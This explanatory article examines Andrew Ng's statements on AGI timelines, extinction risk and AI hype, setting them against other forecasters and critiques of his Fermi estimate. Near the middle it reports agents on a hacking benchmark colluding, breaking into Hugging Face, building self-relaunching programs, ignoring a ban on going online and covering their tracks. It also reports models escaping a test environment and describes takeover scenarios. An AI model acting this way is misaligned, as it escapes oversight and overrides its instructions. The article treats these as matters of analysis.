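# Andrew Ng on AGI timelines, AI hype and the regulation of frontier models

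## What has Andrew Ng said about AGI, and has he changed his mind?

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist, teacher and investor who grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore and made his name at Stanford, where he led the AI laboratory. Around 2011 he started Google Brain, the team that brought large neural networks into Google's products. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in the interview *Andrew Ng* (2020) that people at the time thought deep learning "had been tried and didn't work". About 100,000 people signed up when Stanford put his machine-learning class online, and the class led to Coursera, the online course company he co-founded. He then served as chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Since leaving Baidu he has founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI, AI Fund, which builds start-ups, and Landing AI, which brings AI to established businesses and where he is executive chairman.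 Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) credits him with more than 200 papers. He sets out much of his thinking about the future of AI in the letters that open The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Ng uses the term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by the AI critics Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system could meet OpenAI's standard and still be unable to do many intellectual tasks that people can, in which case Ng would not call it AGI. Definitions now vary so much that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, could announce in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved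 AGI'*, contrasted his claim with the lack of agreement on what the term means.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. People with short timelines think that AGI, or AI able to replace top experts, will probably arrive within a few years. Elon Musk has one of the shortest timelines. He said in January 2026 that AGI would come that year.

Ng's position is really four claims:

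1. AGI is decades away.
2. The fear that AI will cause human extinction has no plausible basis.
3. Interested parties spread both the excitement and the fear, for money, publicity or favourable rules.
4. Governments should regulate what people do with AI, and not the models themselves.

Ng tends to make these claims together, and they support one another, but a reader can accept some and reject the rest. Huang thinks AGI is already here, which contradicts only the claim about timing. A company might warn of catastrophe for selfish reasons and still be right. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 could still want people to start work on its dangers now. The rest of this section covers timing, which Ng has discussed publicly for two decades.

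### The record from 2005 to 2023

Ng is not hostile to the goal of AGI. In 2005 he co-organised a workshop on human-level AI at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. On Stanford's page for the event, the organisers asked how researchers might get closer to human-level AI, or failing that to AI on the level of a dog or a mouse, and whether they could do so by combining the techniques of the time. The speakers included Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and Richard Sutton.

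His best-known remark on the subject came ten years later, and people often misremember what it was about. The full version is in Fusion's *The case against killer robots* (2015), a February interview that survives in the archive of the news site Splinter. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. That might be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, once people have settled the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He added that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that he didn't know which.

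Ng's guess of centuries was about malevolent AI, not AGI. The interviewer also asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, which is closer to AGI, and Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now." He cited machine translation as evidence. The systems of 2015 had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The interviewer noticed that Ng had not answered the question about 40 years.

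In December 2015, at a NIPS symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, Ng changed his comparison from overpopulation on Mars to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, according to *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reported his original remark as being about "general AI", which is not how Ng had put it in February. At a conference in March 2016, he again spoke of killer robots and overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) also reports him saying that he didn't object to committees on the question but didn't want to sit on one.

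The longest AGI timeline attributed to Ng dates from October 2019. The blurb for Exponential View's podcast episode *Creating an AI-First Business with Andrew Ng* (2019) opens with the statement that AGI "won't be with us for at least another 100 years". Whoever wrote the blurb may have made a looser remark sound more definite, so it deserves less weight than a direct quotation.

The archive of The Batch gives no dates for Ng's two letters on AGI, but other issues show when they appeared. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), subtitled "Hope or Hype?", was published on 9 March 2022, because Ng mentioned in the following week's issue, *AI For President* (2022), that he had written about AGI "last week". It is his warmest writing on the subject. He called AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time and told readers who dreamed of working on it to keep dreaming. He wrote that "there's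 no telling if or when it will" exist, but in the next paragraph he was more confident, expecting that some combination of learning algorithms, probably not yet invented, "will get us there someday." He was also glad that the hype had died down. Around a decade earlier, he wrote, entrepreneurs had persuaded investors that even a 1 percent chance of building AGI made a company very valuable, and the hype had scared respectable scientists off the topic, much as failed promises had done with cold fusion.

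After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ng tried to calm people down in his next letter on the topic, *AGI Progress Report* (2023). It ran in the issue *How AI Kingpins Lost in Chatbots, Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* (2023), which also reported that Google had opened its Bard chatbot "on Tuesday", so the letter dates from Wednesday, 22 March 2023. Ng quoted grand statements from IBM about its quiz-show system Watson and from DeepMind about its Go program, and noted that some people had overestimated both systems. He wrote that the past twelve months had brought one year of "wildly exciting progress" on what "might be a 50- or 100-year journey", which is the closest he has come in writing to giving a number for AGI.

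Ng didn't say when this 50-to-100-year journey began, and he hedged the estimate with "might be." It would end between 2072 and 2122 if it began in 2022, or about a decade earlier if it began with the deep-learning boom of the early 2010s.

### From "our lifetime" to "many decades"

Ng's tone shifted a little in 2024. Wright (2024), in *What AI tech leaders say about AGI*, quotes a LinkedIn post in which Ng wrote that "when we get to AGI, it will have come slowly, not overnight," where in 2022 he had used "if." In the summer of 2024 he told the Thai technology outlet Techsauce, "I hope we get there in our lifetime, but I'm not sure." Business Insider's *AI companies that say AGI is close are using dubious definitions* (2024) reported the remark in early September. Ng turned 48 that year, so he was allowing for AGI by roughly the 2060s. The word "decades" also appears in the article, but as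 the reporter's paraphrase.

He also told Techsauce that some companies were using very non-standard definitions of AGI, and that with a low enough bar "of course we could get there in 1 to 2 years." Huang's announcement came about nineteen months later.

Through 2025 and into 2026, Ng mostly complained about hype. At his company's developer conference in New York in November 2025, he told NBC News that AI was both "amazing" and "highly limited". He added that there was "no way" current training methods would get to AGI by themselves, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'*. He began 2026 by proposing his own test for AGI, the Turing-AGI Test, in The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026). In an interview at Davos three weeks later, he argued that companies do real damage when they lower the definition of AGI, because school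 students choose careers and chief executives allocate capital on the belief that it is around the corner. Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of that interview, reports him saying that AGI will take breakthroughs nobody can yet identify.

Ng made his clearest recent statement in a Fast Company interview of 27 February 2026, where he said that "we are closer than before, yet many decades away" from AI on a par with human intelligence. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reproduces the passage.

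Ng appeared on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl on 28 August 2026, according to a Chinese digest of the episode, NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026). According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he attributed his disagreement with Huang to definitions and listed things AI still could not do, such as write a PhD thesis or learn to drive somewhere unfamiliar after a few minutes of practice. He also pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave it a financial reason to declare AGI early, which a renegotiation had since removed. Neither summary reports him repeating a time span for AGI. As of early December 2026, his most recent widely reported interview appears to be one with Bloomberg TV on 17 September. Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) describes it as an attack on those warnings and the motives behind them, with no new date for AGI.

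### How far the forecast has moved

The last column below gives the statements as dates, which are easier to compare. For these dates, "decades" means at least two, "many decades" means at least three, and the 50-year journey starts in 2022.

| When | Wording | Earliest arrival it allows |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 (Exponential View) | "at least another 100 years" | about 2119 |
| March 2023 (*AGI Progress Report*) | "50- or 100-year journey" | about 2072 |
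| September 2024 (Business Insider) | decades, perhaps "in our lifetime" | about 2044 |
| February 2026 (PYMNTS) | "many decades away" | about 2056 |

The exact years are not reliable, because the 2019 line is a blurb and the apparent retreat between 2024 and 2026 depends on the single word "many". The overall direction is still fairly clear. Ng has gone from saying AGI is a century or so away to hoping he will live to see it, and he says himself that it is closer than it was. He has updated in the same direction as the people he argues with, but much less. He also started saying "decades" more recently than his reputation would suggest. His earlier statements gave 50 years, a century, or no estimate at all.

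Ng's belief that the methods of the day are missing something has barely changed. He said so about translation systems in 2015, learning algorithms in 2022 and training recipes in 2025, even though AI improved enormously between these statements.

Ng's definition has been nearly as stable, though perhaps less so than he implies when he appeals to "the original definition". In 2022 he wrote of a system that can learn any mental task "that a typical human can". By 2024 his examples were flying a plane and writing a PhD thesis. Most people never write a thesis, and it isn't obvious that a typical person could. Ng might answer that he always meant the ability to learn, and that an ordinary person could write one with enough years and teaching. That's a fair reply, but he uses "AGI" to cover both a system that matches the typical human and one that matches any human at anything, and the two could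 arrive years apart.

He has changed his mind more visibly about jobs. In 2015 he named job losses as a bigger worry than evil AI, and in 2016 he predicted that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or payments for people to study. If he meant a visible wave of displacement, he was too early, since the United States ended that decade with very low unemployment. In August 2026, with far stronger AI available, he dismissed the idea of a "job apocalypse" and estimated that AI can do 30 to 40 percent of the work in many jobs. He hasn't dropped the worry altogether, though, and said at Davos that displacement in India's outsourcing industry "could be significant" if workers there don't retrain fast enough.

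Ng does not give a calendar year for AGI in any of these statements, or a probability that it arrives by some date. He has given a probability on another AI question, telling a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was roughly one in 10 million. PYMNTS cites a study by researchers at AI Impacts, Oxford and Bonn in which AI experts gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those forecasts can be checked as the years pass. Ng's "many decades away" could mean a 1 percent chance of AGI by 2035 or a 20 percent chance, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for it.

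This makes the forecast easier to refute than to confirm. If a system meets his definition in 2031, Ng will have been wrong, whatever odds he privately had in mind. If no system has met it by 2036, that will be evidence against short timelines, but it won't show that Ng forecast better than someone whose best guess was 2047.

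## Why does he think AGI is decades away, and does the evidence agree?

Ng made his fullest case that AGI is a long way off in *Don't Believe The Hype!*, a letter to readers of The Batch of 12 November 2025. An 18-year-old had emailed him, worried that by the time he graduated AI would leave him nothing meaningful to do and he would live on a universal basic income. Ng reassured him that there would be plenty of work for decades. In the letter, Ng said he used AI every day to build things he couldn't have built a year earlier. But he wouldn't trust a frontier model by itself to prioritise his calendar, screen résumés or order his lunch, which are tasks businesses routinely give to junior staff.

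One of his teams had built a decent résumé screener, but the amount of customisation it took bothered Ng. He thinks most applications need this sort of engineering, largely to give the model the right context. He also finds models much weaker outside text, and he says engineers have only a few, inefficient tools for getting a model to learn from feedback and repeated practice at one task.

The complaint about feedback matters most. A new recruit who screens résumés badly improves within a week of being corrected, whereas a language model's parameters normally don't change with practice as they do in training. The model can still follow corrections in its instructions or in notes it has saved.

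Ng's driving example from the August 2026 podcast is also about learning, specifically how little practice a person needs. He can't mean that computers are unable to drive, because driverless taxis already carry passengers.

He thinks exaggeration about AGI harms investment as well as the students and chief executives he worried about at Davos. He knows venture investors who won't fund applications for fear that the big labs will wipe them out. In a second letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he warned that inflated expectations could lead to a bubble and then a collapse of interest, like the "AI winters" of earlier decades. His reassurance about jobs also depends on his timeline. The AI Wire reports his argument that when AI does part of a job, the part left to humans becomes more valuable, but an AI that met his definition of AGI could do that part too.

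### Who has lowered the bar

Ng argues that companies can promise AGI within a few quarters only by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is a good example. In March 2026 he pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. He declared again on 6 September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and noted that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that on an earnings call in August he had called the milestone senseless and said AGI was already here for certain tasks. Ng would not accept a system as general if that were true only for certain tasks.

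Other people have tried to pin the term down. Days before Huang's March remark, Google DeepMind researchers published a paper proposing a more scientific way to assess general intelligence, drawing on decades of psychological research. Fortune (2026) notes that one of them was Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise "AGI" in the early 2000s. Ng's own proposal, the Turing-AGI Test, is closer to a job trial. It works like this:

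1. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely, and doesn't reveal it in advance.
2. The test subject, which is either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom.
3. The judge has the subject trained for the job.
4. The subject does the job and receives feedback along the way.
5. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

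Ng's example is a call-centre operator, who goes through training and then takes calls. As a hypothetical version, suppose the judge picks the returns desk of a furniture shop. On the first day the subject reads the returns policy and practises with a supervisor. On the second day it takes calls and wrongly refunds a customer for a made-to-order sofa. The supervisor explains that made-to-order goods are an exception. On the third day somebody calls about a table top cut to size. A competent person would see that the exception covers this too. An AI that kept missing such things would fail, even if it knew a lot about furniture from the start.

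Ng prefers this to benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of software problems, because their makers fix the questions in advance. Developers then tune their models to those questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. Alan Turing's original test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in text chat, let the judge ask anything, but it rewarded deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran the test, programs needed to fake human typing errors to fool the judges.

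Ng doesn't say how many different jobs an AI must pass in his proposed test, and success at one call centre would show very little generality. A bigger problem is that the AI works entirely through a computer, without even a webcam. It could therefore pass and still be unable to learn to drive, which PYMNTS reports him giving as an example of an intellectual task that AGI must manage. Yet Ng wrote that teams could aim at his test "to claim the mantle of achieving AGI". That sets a lower bar than his own definition, which is a little awkward given his complaint about others, though the bar is still far higher than Huang's.

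Ng imagined a competition but named no organiser or date, and no results seem to have been published yet. He thought it would be good if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype.

### What the short-timelines side forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. It published much shorter timelines on 10 November 2026, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set out along with their reasoning. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had given his own forecast in October, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Legg followed on 25 November with an estimate that Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). They are not all forecasting the same thing:

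| Forecaster | Milestone | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
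| Legg | Minimal AGI | A system can do the cognitive things people typically can | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |

The AI Futures Project's numbers assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

The first forecast doesn't directly contradict Ng, because an AI that replaced every researcher at OpenAI might still be no use in a call centre. The other forecasts do contradict him. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work, which is more than the Turing-AGI Test requires. Legg's milestone resembles Ng's 2022 wording about what "a typical human" can learn. Hassabis's definition of AGI is nearly the same as Ng's current one, but the two disagree by decades about when it will come. Hassabis has also proposed a demanding test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity.

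The AI Futures Project's main evidence is a report from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought reasons in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that, if METR is right, full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and is also approaching faster.

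In a late-2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same one-off boost later, in which case AI might not be speeding up its own development much at all. This would undercut the most explosive forecasts, but I would be surprised if it were enough to support Ng's estimate of decades.

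Lifland and his co-authors also extrapolated the recent pace without further acceleration, and still projected a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

METR has also analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) tested 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before February and has risen by about 17 percent a year since.

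This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times faster. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The data fit that explanation quite well. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in loss, as Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the gains in between came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. The loss data are good evidence that pretraining is still producing gains, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a model can learn a job from a supervisor, which is what Ng cares about.

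Short timelines have also changed a lot. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2034, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update followed. They deserve credit for publishing these changes, but a forecast that can move by years within months isn't precise.

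Past predictions give Ng limited support. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true, and the misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most high-profile predictions. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected too little. Company leaders were too optimistic, but things they expected in six months mostly took six to 18, so they were usually off by at most a year, far less than several decades.

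### His examples, a year on

Ng's example of a PhD thesis, from August 2026, has aged worst, because AI has since produced two proofs that would each make an extraordinary thesis in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

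Ng could reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas a thesis in history or field biology requires years of finding sources, running studies and responding to a supervisor. That's reasonable, but it replaces "AI can't write a PhD thesis" with a narrower claim about research where feedback is slow and messy.

His point about weakness outside text has held up better. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a general-purpose language model, but it still failed about two times in five in a simulation. The result doesn't come close to showing that a model can learn to drive somewhere new in a few minutes.

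Ng's claims about the calendar and the lunch order are harder to judge, because they were about trusting a model to work by itself. He now recommends desktop agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, so he evidently trusts AI with more office work than his letter might suggest. But he could recommend an agent to someone who will check its work and still not trust it to manage a calendar unsupervised.

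Businesses have been slow to see returns. Fast Company cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, published in early 2026, in which 56 percent reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI over the previous year. Only 12 percent reported both. These figures support Ng's description of AI as it was in 2025, because they would be hard to explain if companies could bring in an AI and train it like a new employee. They are weaker evidence about the future, since firms can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works.

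### From "limited today" to "decades"

Even if Ng is right about every limitation, it doesn't follow that AGI is decades away. A limitation could last thirty years or eighteen months, and we can't tell which from a list of things AI can't do.

Ng thinks AGI needs breakthroughs that nobody can yet identify. Many researchers have shared his doubt that current methods are enough. Voss reports that in a March 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The survey is now old, and its question was about methods, not dates, so someone could expect current methods to fail and still expect better ones by 2030.

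New ideas can arrive quickly, as one of Ng's own examples shows. In 2015 he cited machine translation as an example of how far AI had to go. He was right that it needed new ideas, but they arrived within two years. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A toy calculation shows how Ng's forecast depends on the number of breakthroughs he thinks are missing. It treats the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 as the last two breakthroughs of the right size, and assumes that such breakthroughs arrive at random, about once every seven years. If AGI needs one more, there is about a 50 percent chance of getting it within five years. If it needs three more, the chance within five years is about 4 percent, and it takes almost twenty years to reach 50 percent. "Decades"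 is therefore a sensible forecast for someone who thinks several big ideas are missing, but not if they think we need only one.

Two data points are too few to trust the seven-year figure, and the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the search for breakthroughs. If AI made breakthroughs come 1.7 times as fast, the average gap would shrink to about four years, and three breakthroughs would take about twelve. To defend "many decades", Ng would need to argue that many ideas are missing, or that AI won't help much in finding them. He hasn't said how many he thinks are missing.

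## Are warnings of extinction hype, as he says?

Ng has been far more exact about extinction than about AGI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates and many leading researchers signed it. Ng replied on Twitter, "I have to admit, I don't get it," according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*, and asked his followers for their thoughts. By December he had talked to many of the prominent people who worried about extinction and still saw no plausible path to it. He said so at a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 and supported his view with a calculation.

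### One in ten million

The calculation is a Fermi estimate, a rough probability that comes from splitting a question into steps, guessing each and multiplying. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, applied it to an AI takeover that kills everyone within the next 100 years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Somebody might ask it to cut carbon emissions, say, and it decides that the best way is to get rid of people. Ng put this below 1 in 1,000, because AI systems already know that we want them to obey laws and avoid harm.
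2. Other leading AI systems fail to spot the rogue and stop it. He put this below 1 in 100.
3. The rogue gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people who control nuclear weapons. He put this below 1 in 100 too, because of the safeguards around such weapons.

The product is 1 in 10 million. At that rate, Ng added, it would take AI about a billion years to wipe us out.

He called the example hypothetical and said he meant it to illustrate the method "rather than give a definitive answer". He admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. But he wrote that he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless, so it's reasonable to treat the number as a rough guide to his view.

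Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to this estimate, though people have argued about the method for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, calls the usual mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". If you split an event into enough steps and never give any step a high probability, the overall probability always comes out small. For example, five steps at 80 percent each multiply to 33 percent.

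Multiplying is still correct if each number is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have happened*:

P(extinction) = P(rogue) × P(not stopped, given rogue) × P(gains the means, given rogue and not stopped)

Ng doesn't say whether he meant his numbers this way, and his reasons suggest that he considered each step separately. An AI that had evaded every other leading system would probably be very good at hiding and at manipulating people, and those skills would also help it get weapons. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, told the same forum that AI was unlikely to stop at human level, and pointed out that machines soon passed humans for good in chess and similar tasks. The chance that other systems fail to stop a rogue AI may also depend on why it went rogue. If developers train their models in similar ways, a flaw that turns one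 system against people might also affect the systems meant to catch it.

Ng's 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction includes the risk from every top AI system over a century. If developers release ten a year, the average risk per system would have to be about one in a million. He is this confident because he thinks AI understands what we want, but a system that can state a rule correctly can still break it.

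Agents did break rules in 2026, as Ng's own newsletter, The Batch, reported in *Halloween 2026* (2026). While OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark in July, about 1,200 that it had meant to keep isolated shared more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 700 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that relaunched themselves after deletion. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, adds that the agents had been explicitly told not to go online and tried to cover their tracks.

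The agents were trying to get a secret code for the benchmark, and nothing suggests that they aimed to harm people, so they fall well short of the rogue in Ng's scenario. Their behavior does more to undermine his hope that AI systems will police each other. Ng could answer that he meant rival companies' systems, which may be less likely to cooperate than agents from the same lab.

His estimate also covers only one route to disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a September 2026 warning by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Christiano wrote that if we build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die." An AI takeover that killed most people, or that left everyone alive but powerless, would not count toward Ng's estimate. Neither would a terrorist's use of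 AI to make a bioweapon, which Ng discussed separately without giving a number.

The result depends almost entirely on the probabilities chosen for the three steps. Someone who chooses 10, 50 and 20 percent gets 1 percent, which is 100,000 times Ng's answer.

Even a reader who finds Ng's inputs convincing should allow for being wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that his whole picture is mistaken and the true risk is 1 percent, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, a thousand times his total. For it to add no more than his original estimate, he would have to be 99.999 percent sure of his picture of the next hundred years.

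Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, also multiplies the probabilities of the steps. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he averages the product over a range of possible inputs, which could come from a poll of experts. High guesses can raise such an average a lot. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used uncertain inputs and got an average of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He thinks averages mislead here, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. He presented this conclusion as radically optimistic, but his average is 160,000 times Ng's figure.

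### What Ng can say in reply

The critics are guessing as well. The estimates of 10, 50 and 20 percent aren't based on data, and informed people's guesses can change a lot. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, saying in 2023 that his probability of doom was above 80 percent, up from around 20 percent two years earlier.

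Ng also argued that nobody can prove a negative. He said he couldn't prove that AI won't kill us all, any more than he could prove that our radio signals won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. This is a decent answer to the argument that he might be wrong, because that argument could make almost any fear look serious. The argument only works if there's some reason to think the risk would be as high as 1 percent if Ng were mistaken. With AI, people who build the systems think the risk is higher than that and can describe how extinction would happen, though Ng doesn't think their opinions should count for much.

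His reason comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about a tsunami will picture tsunamis and overestimate the chance of one. Ng thinks AI scientists do the same with AI catastrophes. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds, from Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts get much less accurate as they reach further ahead. If so, a poll of AI researchers may just average their bias. But if we can't forecast more than about ten years out, we also can't know that the risk over a century is 1 in 10 million.

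So Ng's number is far too confident, but that doesn't make 10 percent right.

### The charge that people profit from fear

Ng also has an explanation for why so many people disagree with him. In the Senate statement, he said that large companies hype fear to get licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that non-profits raise money to fight "phantoms", and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. He granted that some people are sincerely worried. He had already made this accusation against big technology companies that autumn in an interview with The Australian Financial Review, which SiliconANGLE (2023) covered.

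He expanded on this in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch's Halloween issue of 30 October 2024. He added other people with a motive to warn of doom: entrepreneurs who attract investors by hinting that a technology that could destroy the world must be valuable, legislators who want to play the saviour, and people who hope to sell compliance services. He also described a more innocent process, in which someone gives a mild warning, gets attention, gives a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent. But he conceded that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight."

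He was less careful on Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026. He called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin looked for a campaign behind the latest wave of warnings and instead found people imitating each other. Within days, tech workers had turned one researcher's resignation post into a running joke.

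AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning group that wants tougher rules for AI companies, makes a case similar to Ng's in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. The group doubts that chief executives secretly planned the strategy, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked on politicians and journalists. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is blunter, putting the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 percent, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Nvidia sells chips for AI, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

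Fear and profit coincided on 30 November 2026, when a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption that protects much of online banking. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*, recounts that Anthropic said nothing until its paper, published that evening, showed the rumour to be false. That morning its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's shares had jumped. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci cited the episode in a New York Times essay arguing that labs profit from panics. Parekh is inclined to disagree. The timing looks bad for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that anyone there planned the panic.

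### People the charge doesn't fit well

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, answered Ng in 2023. He said that if the fear was a big-tech conspiracy, it was odd that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Bengio, a professor with no frontier model to sell, described his worries at the same Senate forum as Ng. Ng could say that both men gain attention and speaking fees, but both already had plenty of invitations. People well outside the labs also worry about lesser catastrophes. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and elsewhere, and found AI to be a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology.

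Warnings from the labs' own employees are harder to judge. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says the letter followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment. Many signatories presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, but rules that slowed every company might also protect the current leaders.

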